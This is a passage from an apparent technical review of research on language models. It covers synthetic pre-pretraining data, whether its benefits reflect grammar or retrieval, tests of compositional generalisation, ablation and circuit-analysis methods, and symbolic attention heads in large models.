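*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the benefits last in bigger models that train for longer on more varied text. The models had 500 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion weights. The three smaller sizes each trained on four mixtures of text, giving 12 settings. One mixture was pure web text, and the others also contained code and mathematics. The artificial phase again lasted 500 steps, but the batches were much larger, so it contained about a billion tokens. Ordinary training then ran for 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens.

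They evaluated the models on ten benchmarks of reading comprehension, school science, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. They averaged the scores over checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000 and called a gain stable if it was larger than its standard deviation across those checkpoints. In 9 of the 12 settings, k-Shuffle Dyck raised the benchmark average by at least 0.6 points, and the mean gain in those nine was 1.6. Replacing the brackets with 500 extra steps of ordinary text changed the average by only −0.2 to +0.4 points, depending on model size.

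BLiMP scores give little evidence that better grammar was behind these gains. They rose in 9 of the 12 settings, but only one of those gains was stable, compared with 10 stable gains in the benchmark average. In the breakdown, neither syntax nor word endings showed a stable gain.

The researchers also used a test called verbatim retrieval, in which a passage contains a list of nouns and later repeats it. A model that can look back and copy the list will predict the second occurrence well. Pre-pretraining on brackets lowered the loss on these passages in all 12 settings, and the improvement was stable in 7. Hu, Petty and colleagues had also reported improvements on this test and on BLiMP.

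Yamaguchi and colleagues then tried other artificial data on the 3-billion-weight model. In the task called Set, the model reads a list of random numbers and writes it out again without the repeats, so that 1 2 2 becomes 1 2. Another task used neural cellular automata (NCA). As Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, describe the method, a small network with random weights updates each cell of a 12-by-12 grid according to the cells around it. The language model has to predict how the grid develops. Each sequence has its own update rule, which the model must work out from the earlier grids. Nothing in this data resembles grammar. The results below are changes relative to a model without an artificial phase, averaged over the four text mixtures:

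| Artificial phase | Benchmark average | BLiMP | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| MP-STRUCT Core | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| NCA | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Set | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

NCA data helped about as much as brackets on the benchmarks and gave the largest average BLiMP gain of the four. So none of these benefits, including better grammar scores, requires a grammar-like language.

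The benefits lasted when the researchers extended training to 100 billion tokens for the 3-billion-weight model on two of the mixtures, and to 75.5 billion for the 7-billion-weight model. They compared models with and without brackets at 14 points in these runs, and the benchmark average was always higher with brackets. At the last comparison in each run, the gains were 1.6 and 1.2 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger one. On one mixture, the smaller model with brackets scored higher after 63 billion tokens than the one without did after 84 billion.

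Brackets still helped when the researchers added code and mathematics to the text, although both are full of nested structure. When they raised the share of mathematics in one mixture from 1.3% to 17%, the gain from brackets was 2.0 points instead of 1.9. When they removed all web text, the gain fell to 0.2.

### Grammar or retrieval

Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that pre-pretraining teaches a model to find particular items far back in the text. The model must find the opening bracket to match a closing one, and it must look up the same part of the previous grid to predict a cell in an automaton. They say the Set task only requires a running record of which numbers have appeared. This would explain why Set didn't help, and why the most consistent gains came on benchmarks where the answer depends on an earlier passage.

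It also fits the pruning experiment. Attention heads that learned to find earlier brackets would help find a verb's subject, but also a name mentioned three paragraphs ago. Mita and colleagues had already made a related argument, that landmarks help because they make the other end of a dependency easier to locate.

The evidence against a lasting grammatical advantage is fairly strong. If models with and without brackets score about the same on grammar but continue to differ in benchmark scores for tens of billions of tokens, the kind of grammar that BLiMP tests is unlikely to explain why the difference lasts.

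It is weaker evidence against a temporary advantage. The averages begin at step 5,000, after more than 10 billion tokens, when BLiMP scores have often already made most of their gains. A model that learned grammar twice as fast in the first few billion tokens could look no different by then. Hu, Petty and colleagues stopped at 1.6 billion tokens or fewer, when a head start would still have been visible, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

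BLiMP scores were also noisy. In the 100-billion-token run on one mixture, the differences between the models with and without brackets were −3.1, −10.3, −1.2, +1.3 and −0.6 points at successive checkpoints. A true gain of 0.6 points, like the one Mita and colleagues found, would be too small to detect among such large swings. Nine improvements out of 12 are still weak evidence of a gain, since 12 coin flips give nine or more heads only about 7% of the time. The improvement on repeated lists was much more consistent. It appeared in all 12 cases, and 12 coin flips all come up heads only about once in 4,000 tries.

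The evidence for retrieval is also incomplete. Yamaguchi and colleagues calculated the loss over the whole passage rather than just the repeated nouns, so a model that was slightly better at predicting any text would also have a lower loss. The reductions in loss also don't match the benchmark gains closely. For models with 3 billion weights, the loss on repeated lists fell by 0.056 on one mixture, where the benchmark average didn't change, and by only 0.030 on another, where the average rose by 1.8 points.

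Bracket strings may not require retrieval. To check a k-Shuffle Dyck string, a model can keep a running count of open brackets of each kind, which is why C-RASP can define the language. If two round brackets are open, a `)` could close either, so the model has no particular position to find. A transformer might look back at earlier brackets anyway, but the task is closer to the running record in Set than the retrieval account suggests. Copying, by contrast, is pure retrieval, and Hu, Petty and colleagues found that it didn't help in any amount they tested.

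Set's failure is hard to interpret because the same task has succeeded elsewhere. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that it was one of the three best kinds of artificial data for improving later training on text and code. They used a few million tokens in short sequences and computed the loss only on the output list. Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion tokens in long sequences, and the loss they define covers every token, including the random numbers, which no model can predict. In the earlier experiments with brackets, random strings and overly long phases of training on artificial data both did harm, so either the random numbers or the length of the phase could explain the 7.2-point drop.

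Jiang and colleagues also have direct evidence that Set can teach retrieval. They trained two-layer transformers on artificial data and then on a task where the model reads 30 pairs of symbols and has to recall the partner of one of them. Accuracy was 11% without the artificial data and 19% when they kept all the weights learned from Set. When they kept only the attention weights and randomized the rest, it rose to 89%. Set had taught the attention layers something useful for retrieval, but the MLP blocks had obscured it. Training first on bracket strings raised accuracy on this task from about 10% to 98%. Shuffling the symbols in their best artificial data removed the benefit.

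In larger models that went on to train on ordinary text, however, Jiang and colleagues got more benefit from keeping the MLP blocks. A model that kept only those blocks from the artificial phase needed 42% of the usual web text to reach the same perplexity, while a model that kept all the weights needed 55%. Only attention can move information from one position to another, so a benefit that remains when the attention layers are reset to random weights can't be a ready-made ability to retrieve. With NCA data, Lee and colleagues found instead that the attention layers accounted for most of the benefit. There may well be more than one mechanism, and different data may strengthen different ones.

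Most of these comparisons also rest on single training runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues used three seeds for only one of their settings, and comparing checkpoints from the same run doesn't show how much the result depends on the starting weights. They have good grounds for rejecting better grammar, as measured by BLiMP, as the main reason for the lasting gains, but retrieval is so far only a plausible alternative explanation.

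### Effects on multi-step reasoning

The ten benchmarks in that study require little complex reasoning. They include the easy half of ARC, HellaSwag and tests of everyday common sense, but no multi-step mathematics. The last-word test, LAMBADA, counts for a quarter of the average because it is the only test in one of four equally weighted categories. That category gained more than the others at every model size.

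Lee and colleagues did include mathematics. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 164 million tokens of NCA data, then on mathematical web pages, and finally on the training problems from GSM8K. They gave it 32 attempts at each test problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The NCA phase raised the success rate from 36.6% to 37.9%, a statistically significant but very small gain. This scoring method also favours models whose attempts vary more. On a broader collection of reasoning tasks, with four attempts each, the NCA phase raised the score from 25.9% to 36.5%, while using ordinary web text in place of the NCA data gave 29.7%. On a programming test, the gain was not significant.

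Cellular automata contain no syntax, so these results show that a phase of training on artificial data can improve reasoning scores without teaching any grammar directly. Such a phase may still help a model learn grammar indirectly, because NCA data also improved BLiMP scores in the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues.

A more obvious way to prepare a model for reasoning is to train it on logic. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, built formal proofs from 247 rules of inference. One rule derives "Q or P" from "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". The model reads the premises, the steps so far and the goal, all in symbols, and has to produce the next step. Cheng et al. trained a model with 254 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens of these proofs, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

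They measured progress with 17 simple tasks from the collection that Liu, Sun and colleagues used to study the order of learning:

| Artificial phase | Average on 17 tasks | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 11.18 |
| Set, Sort and Union | 76.8% | 11.09 |
| Brackets | 80.3% | 11.07 |
| Logic | 87.4% | 11.07 |

The model that began with logic reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model with no artificial phase. BLiMP accuracy hardly differed among the four models. It reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens in all of them and then stayed there, while scores on the other tasks kept rising and the gaps between models persisted. Perplexity didn't distinguish the logic model from the brackets model either, so neither measure showed the largest difference between these models.

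The size of that difference is less certain than the table suggests. Cheng and colleagues trained each version only once at this length. They kept only the tasks on which at least one model with an artificial phase reached 80%, which would exclude any task that only the ordinary model learned. The tasks involve changing word forms, manipulating strings, finding facts in short passages and combining simple operations. Cheng and colleagues did not test reasoning in ordinary language, so their results, even for the logic-trained model, provide no direct evidence about it.

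The closest link between nested structure and multi-step reasoning comes from Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. Their artificial data simulates a stack, a form of memory in which the last item added is the first one removed. For comparison they used a queue, which removes the oldest item first. Both versions start from the same instructions:

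| Memory | Instructions | What the model must write |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | add A, add B, remove, add C | C A |
| Queue | add A, add B, remove, add C | B C |

The stack requires the same kind of matching as nested brackets, since each "remove" cancels the most recent "add" that has not already been cancelled. A queue is simpler because its final contents are always the most recently added items. A model can count the removals, skip that many items and copy the rest.

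Shinnick and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on stack data and then on web text. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions that require combining several facts from supplied passages. To answer "In which country was the composer of *Carmen* born?", for example, a model has to identify the composer before it can look for the birthplace. On MuSiQue, a collection of such questions, the stack phase raised the smaller model's score by 3.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the correct answer. Each result is an average over nine models, from three pretraining seeds and three fine-tuning seeds. The stack phase left the smaller model's perplexity about the same and made the larger model's slightly worse.

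Scores rose on every type of question where one answer leads to the next, but not consistently on questions that compare or merge separate facts. Training on a queue first was worse than starting with random weights. Much of the benefit remained when the stack worked normally but the model had to write its final contents in random order, so keeping track of the contents seems to have mattered more than writing them in the right order.

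This result narrows the retrieval account. Both the stack and the queue require a model to use information from earlier positions, but only the stack helped. Copying also failed to help in the experiments by Hu, Petty and colleagues. Together, these results suggest that looking back is not enough and that a model benefits more from working out which earlier item is relevant, which is useful both for grammar and for answering a question in two steps.

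Timing mattered too, as it had for the penalty on BERT's attention. The stack phase helped most when it came before training on text and less when the researchers inserted it partway through. When it came afterwards, it gave no average benefit on the questions. The early advantage therefore seems to come from changing what the model learns from text, not just from adding a skill the model could pick up at any time.

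These models are very small and needed fine-tuning to answer the questions, and a higher score on chains of two to four facts is still far from complex reasoning in general. The experiment also didn't measure grammar, so it can't show whether better syntax contributed to the improvement. Researchers could find out by testing the stack and queue models on well-controlled minimal pairs throughout training. If the stack models answered chain questions better but learned grammar no sooner or better than the queue models, both abilities could draw on similar operations without reasoning depending on syntax.

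## Checking whether a model reuses learned structure

A person who can form passives and questions can also combine the two, turning "The baker took the muffin away" into "Was the muffin taken away by the baker?" without having practised the combination. A language model that has learned transformations as separate operations should be able to do the same, and tests of compositional generalisation check whether it can. Researchers can also look inside a model for components used for both grammar and reasoning. Some overlap seems likely if reasoning draws on grammatical structure.

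### Combining two transformations

Michelle Chen et al. fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on their transformation pairs. Each prompt contains a letter that stands for a transformation and a sentence to transform, as in "Transform (A): The teacher graded the exams", and the model has to write "The exams were graded by the teacher". For a chain of two transformations, the label combines both letters, as in "A+B", and the model has to write both the intermediate and final sentences.

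They trained three versions. For the first, they adjusted all the weights. For the second, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, here 0.52% of the model's size. For the third, they also used LoRA, but with training chains that had no intermediate sentences, to test whether a model could work out the separate operations from their combined results alone.

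They kept two combinations, A+C and H+E, out of the training data. An exact match requires the expected text. A partial match requires a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8, where

J = number of different words in both texts / number of different words in either text

These are the full results, in percent:

| Test | Exact: all weights | Exact: LoRA | Exact: LoRA, no intermediates | Partial: all weights | Partial: LoRA | Partial: LoRA, no intermediates |
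|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transformation | 54.8 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Familiar pairs | 37.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 87.0 | 81.9 |
| Familiar pairs, first step supplied | – | 82.7 | 74.4 | – | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Unseen pairs | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 45.8 | 49.3 |
| Unseen pairs, first step supplied | – | 4.9 | 8.5 | – | 9.9 | 32.2 |

Michelle Chen et al. conclude that a model fine-tuned on this little data can't flexibly recombine what it has learned. They also think adjusting all the weights worked so badly because the small dataset probably made training unstable and led to overfitting. The scores are consistent with a failure to combine operations, but several are too odd to accept without question.

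### What the scores can hide

The partial score ignores word order, which is much of what these transformations change. "She can swim" and "Can she swim?" contain the same three words, apart from capitals and punctuation, so their similarity is 3/3. A model that copied the statement unchanged would get full marks for the question. So would a model that wrote "The teacher was thanked by the student" when the right answer was "The student was thanked by the teacher".

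Extraposition only moves a phrase, so copying the input always passes the similarity test. Copying can also pass when the target is a passive, if the sentence is long enough. For example, if the active sentence has eight different words and the passive only adds "was" and "by", the similarity is 8/10, which is exactly the threshold. The partial scores of 46% and 49% on unseen pairs are therefore weak evidence that the models could partly combine the operations.

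The exact-match scores on familiar pairs have a different problem. Both LoRA models scored 0%, although more than 80% of their answers had nearly all the right words. A model that gets 96.4% of single transformations right should get about 93% of two-step chains right if it can apply the steps in sequence and its errors are independent. Even a model that was bad at combining steps should get a few chains right. The version with all its weights adjusted was much worse at single transformations but still got 37.2% of the chains right.

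A score of exactly zero looks more like a formatting problem. Suppose the scoring program compares the output with only the final question, but the model also writes the intermediate passive sentence. "The muffin was taken away by the baker" and "Was the muffin taken away by the baker?" have the same words, so the two together have a similarity of 1 to the question alone but can never match it exactly. This would produce scores very like 0% exact and 87% partial. It doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the model trained without intermediate sentences also scored 0%, and it should have written only the final question. Reading a few dozen outputs would probably show whether formatting is the cause.

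When the researchers supplied the correct first step, the exact score on familiar pairs rose to 82.7%. The model may have been able to carry out one step but not two. The score could also have risen because the model had only one sentence left to write, which could have removed a formatting problem.

On unseen pairs, the model gave the exact answer in only 4.9% of cases when the first step was supplied, or 8.5% for the version without intermediates. This is surprising because the model then had only to apply the second transformation, and it is right on 96% of single transformations. Michelle Chen et al. report that supplying the first step improved performance, but this is true only of exact matches. The partial scores fell from 46% to 10% and from 49% to 32%. The unfamiliar label may have confused the models even where they could perform the operation.

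The choice of held-out pairs may have made things worse. Michelle Chen et al. don't define the letters, but if they follow the order in which the paper lists the ten transformations, A+C is extraposition followed by a passive, and H+E is raising followed by a passive. This reading is likely because both are among the eight chains in the dataset, although the sample prompt uses A for a passive.

If it is right, the test used the two chains with the most doubtful answers. In one, moving "from the university" changes the meaning. The other loses the past tense in "The chef seems to place the ingredients", so a model that correctly wrote "seems to have placed" would be marked wrong under exact match. Transformation H also changes direction between examples. The single examples turn "John seems to me to be honest" into "It seems to me that John is honest", but the printed chain starts with "It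 seems that" and goes the other way, so a model that had learned H perfectly would get it wrong.

Removing these two chains would leave 2,886 examples of six kinds for training and validation. None of the six starts with extraposition or ends with the passive variant in H+E, so the models would have had to put familiar operations in new positions as well as new pairs. Two pairs are too few to show which of these difficulties mattered, and a better test would hold out many more pairs.

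### Whether fine-tuning is the obstacle

When a model fails to combine operations after fine-tuning, the cause may also lie more in the fine-tuning than in the model. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers, with a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and gets a reward for good ones. Both stages used only problems that apply three functions in a row, f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). On new combinations of two to eight functions, the model with only fine-tuning quickly lost accuracy as the chains got longer. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on these combinations by 40.3% on average, and by much less on combinations the model had already practised.

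The model trained with reinforcement learning was also far better at the single functions, though it had never been trained on them separately. Michelle Chen et al. left out the intermediate sentences in the hope of getting this result.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar contrast for Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model. After fine-tuning on combined problems, it scored 10.5% on the zero-shot test. When it first learned the component skills and then practised combining them through reinforcement learning, it scored 36.9%. Neither study used grammatical transformations, so someone would have to repeat the experiment on passives and questions to see whether the contrast holds there. But a low score after supervised fine-tuning doesn't establish a general limit on what a model can combine.

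A model could also have well-organised representations and still fail to generalise. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues found that vectors store words together with their grammatical roles, yet in earlier experiments, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. The researchers suggest that training may organise the vectors only for combinations that occur in the data. They compare this to a table of word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". If the training text never contained "queen", the table would have no sensible entry for it, even if the other entries were neatly arranged. Similarly, neat clusters of transformations in a model's vectors would not guarantee that the model can combine them.

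### Removing one component at a time

To find out which parts of Llama 3 8B carry out the transformations, Michelle Chen et al. used ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring what changes. They set the output of one attention head or MLP block to zero and computed

Δp = p(correct token, full model) − p(correct token, component set to zero)

They did this only for single transformations. MLP blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention heads for 35%, and no single head was indispensable. Layers 24 to 32 accounted for 38% of the effect, which is only moderately more than an even share, since they make up more than a quarter of the network's 32 layers. The researchers describe this as a concentration in the late layers.

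They also converted the vectors at each layer directly into next-token probabilities. The correct token's probability was near zero before layer 20 and rose steeply in the last third of the layers. This shows when the answer becomes readable as a next token, which may be long after the model has computed the structure. The conversion normally operates only on the last layer's vectors, so it can easily miss information that earlier layers store in another form.

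Setting a component to zero can be misleading because the component would rarely produce zero itself. Suppose one coordinate of its output is always between 4.8 and 5.2, and later layers have learned to work with a value of about 5. Setting the coordinate to zero removes the small variation, which might carry information about the sentence. But it also lowers the coordinate by about 5, which never happened in training, and the model may fail because of that shift alone.

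*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends two alternatives. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over many inputs, which would be about 5 here. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different input. Both remove only the information that varies between inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) considers resampling probably the most principled choice, since the replacement is always a value the model computed. Resampling doesn't solve the problem completely. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that nearly any change to one component gives the model a combination of values that it would almost never produce by itself.

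The division between MLP blocks and attention heads is also hard to interpret because an MLP block is a whole sublayer, while a head is a small part of one. If several heads perform the same function, removing any one of them has little effect, so adding up the individual effects underestimates their combined effect.

MLP blocks also have a large share in tasks that aren't about grammar. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the components that matter most for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but made up as much as 41% of those that mattered most. With one search method, disabling another task's components lowered accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.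 Michelle Chen et al. would need to repeat their measurement on tasks that don't involve syntax to show that their 65% figure is related to it.

### Circuits for grammar and for other tasks

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) made a direct comparison in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, on five formal and five functional tasks:

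| Group | Task | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |
| Formal | pronoun gender | Maria said that | she |
| Formal | words like "ever" | The customer that the managers liked has | never |
| Formal | word categories | Roses are a type of | flower |
| Formal | plurals of invented words | First, there was one trult. Now there are two | trults |
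| Functional | who receives something | Alice and Bob went to the store. Then Alice gave a bottle of water to | Bob |
| Functional | contents of boxes | The apple is in Box F, … Box F contains the | apple |
| Functional | colours of objects | I see an orange textbook, … What color is the textbook? | orange |
| Functional | comparing years | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 | 43 or later |
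| Functional | capitals | France, whose capital, | Paris |

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, made up of connections between components, that does most of the work. They ran the model on a normal text and replaced the signals on all other connections with signals from a changed text, such as "The key on the cabinet". This avoids zeros altogether. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still prefer "are". They measured this with

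F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

where m is the full model's score, m₀ is its score on the changed text and m_C is the circuit's score. For agreement, the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. If the full model scores 0.8, the changed text gives −0.7 and the circuit scores 0.6, then F is 1.3/1.5, or 0.87. Hanna and colleagues accepted the smallest circuit with an F of at least 0.85. On average, these circuits contained from 0.7% of a model's connections for agreement to 3% for colours.

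They then compared the circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Transfer is the F that one task's circuit achieves on another task. These are the medians:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

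An overlap of 0.11 means that two circuits of equal size share about a fifth of their connections. That is far more than chance, since two random circuits that each contain 2% of the model's connections would have an overlap of about 0.01. But the formal circuits overlap with one another only slightly more than with functional ones. These models seem to have no single grammar circuit that resembles the language areas of the human brain.

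The transfer scores fit a division between form and function better. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The division was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons. They consider transfer a valid measure of similarity alongside overlap because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. Even so, a typical formal circuit recovers only about a ninth of the performance on another formal task.

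Functional tasks come as written text, so a model might need its grammar circuits just to read them. Hanna and colleagues checked this with two tasks that contain no sentences, arithmetic (such as "25 + 3 =") and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal circuits by 0.09 on average, nearly as much as the circuits for tasks written in sentences did, so reading the question doesn't explain most of the overlap. Much of the overlap consists of connections between MLP blocks, and every circuit included all of these blocks. But when the researchers removed the connections common to all tasks, the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

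The circuits for the two groups of tasks might differ because some tasks require retrieval, rather than because the model handles grammar and reasoning separately. In three of the functional tasks, the answer is a word that the model has to find earlier in the text, whereas most of the formal tasks require it to choose a suitable form or type of word. Retrieval may also explain why training on brackets helps. None of the functional tasks requires a long chain of reasoning, so harder reasoning might still make more use of grammar.

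The overlap figures also depend on how researchers search for circuits. Li and Subramani used Hanna and colleagues' search method and one other. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, measured over whole components. Circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 when both were found with Hanna and colleagues' method, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of task.

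Evidence from single units also suggests that a model uses several mechanisms for grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the grammar-sensitive units they had selected for each of BLiMP's 67 sets. Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of these units, while agreement and other phenomena shared only 6% to 8%. For quantifiers and irregular word forms, even sets within the same category shared few units. No unit was selected for all 67 sets. If reasoning does depend on syntax, researchers will have to specify which part of syntax it depends on.

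### Three kinds of attention heads

Some of the best evidence for abstract structure in a large model comes from a task with no grammar in it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B sequences of three arbitrary tokens that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. An ABA problem might look like this:

*lamp river lamp*
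*stone music stone*
*paper tiger …*

The pattern is ABA, so the right answer is "paper". If it were ABB, the answer would be "tiger". The words are unrelated, so knowing which words often occur together doesn't help. Llama 3 70B got 95% right after two examples. Psychologists have used the same patterns to argue that people process abstract symbols.

Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention heads that work in sequence to solve the problem. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare words within an example. At the second "lamp", they attend to the first "lamp" and pass on the position of the match but little information about the word itself. The result works like a variable, "A". In an ABB example, the third word would match the second, which gives "B".

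In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict the next variable. At the end of the unfinished line, they attend to the last word of each of the two complete examples. Both words have the variable A, so the heads predict another A. In the later layers, retrieval heads turn the variable back into a word. They attend to the word with the variable A in the unfinished line, "paper", and raise its probability.

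To test this account, the researchers ran the model on two prompts and copied the outputs of particular heads from one to the other. The first prompt contained "lamp river lamp" and ended with "paper tiger". The second contained "river lamp lamp" and ended with "tiger paper". The right answer to both is "paper", but it has the role A in the first prompt and B in the second. When the researchers copied the outputs of abstraction or induction heads from the second prompt into the first, the model shifted towards "tiger". Since "tiger" isn't the answer to either prompt, the heads can't simply have passed on a word. The shift is what we would expect if they passed on the role B, which "tiger" has in the first prompt.

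Removing the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead removed the least relevant heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of the model's heads to get the same result. The variables weren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contained some information about the particular words. This might be one reason the content of a problem can affect how well a model reasons about it.

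### Where the abstraction comes from

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences to see what makes such mechanisms appear. To detect them, they took the average vector at the third word in ABA examples and in ABB examples. They then subtracted one average and added the other while the model worked on a new problem. The flip rate is the share of problems on which the model then gave the answer that the opposite rule would give. Their results depended strongly on the variety of the training data:

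| What varied | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that always had the same role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The last row is the most relevant to language. When each word always had role A or always had role B, the models could solve the training problems by memorizing each word's role. They did almost perfectly on new problems of the same kind, but with a vocabulary of 100 words, they failed when Li and Webb swapped the roles. These models are much like the networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject.

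Models with small vocabularies developed the abstract mechanism long after they had learned to give the right answers. In one comparison with a 50-word vocabulary, the flip rate took about 6.5 times as many steps to rise as accuracy did. Small transformers similarly learned hierarchical rules late, and they also learned them more reliably when the training sentences had more varied structures.

The network's design mattered much less. Transformers without some of their usual features still had flip rates of about 90% to 100%. Even a plain MLP, which has no attention, reached 100%, though it took about twice as many steps to learn the task.

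These small models developed the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues had found, but not the symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. They applied the rule by rotating the vectors at the last position, so that the right word ended up where the model reads off its answer. Li and Webb suspect that the other two kinds of heads emerge only with more varied rules or more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they haven't tested this.

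### Whether this abstraction is syntax

The heads that Yang and colleagues found treat a word according to its role, whatever the word is, and syntax requires this too. But the ABA rule, in which the third word is the same as the first, depends only on order and on whether two words match. It involves no phrases, parts of speech or nesting, so it isn't hierarchical. A model couldn't work out which auxiliary to move in a question by checking whether words are identical. The results are good evidence that a language model can learn abstract variables, and they make it more plausible that it uses them for grammar too, but they don't show that the same heads handle both ABA patterns and syntax.

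McCoy, Soulos and colleagues come closer to connecting syntax and reasoning, because they used one method on grammar, arithmetic, logic and computer code. They studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which correctly turned 94% of their sentences into the passive and did even better at forming questions. The model's vectors fitted the same role-based scheme in all four domains, and replacing the vectors with approximations lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

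Editing the vectors could also change the structure of a problem. Swapping the positions of two numbers in a calculation produced the expected new answer 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0% of the time, and moving a relative clause worked 95.8% of the time, although this sometimes required a verb to change from singular to plural. The results on the grammar tasks are much closer to syntax than ABA is, because edits that respected the structure of the sentence usually worked, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed.

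Two tasks can use similar formats without sharing any mechanism, just as two programs can both store data in lists without sharing any code. The roles that worked best also differed between tasks, such as "adjective of the object" for sentences and "second letter in the list" for code, and McCoy, Soulos and colleagues fitted a separate set of vectors for each task. A stronger test would be to find the symbol abstraction heads in a model that can also form passives, replace their outputs with their outputs on other inputs, and measure the effect on passives and on multi-step problems. If this hurt performance on both more than doing the same to other heads in those layers, grammar and reasoning would share at least one mechanism.
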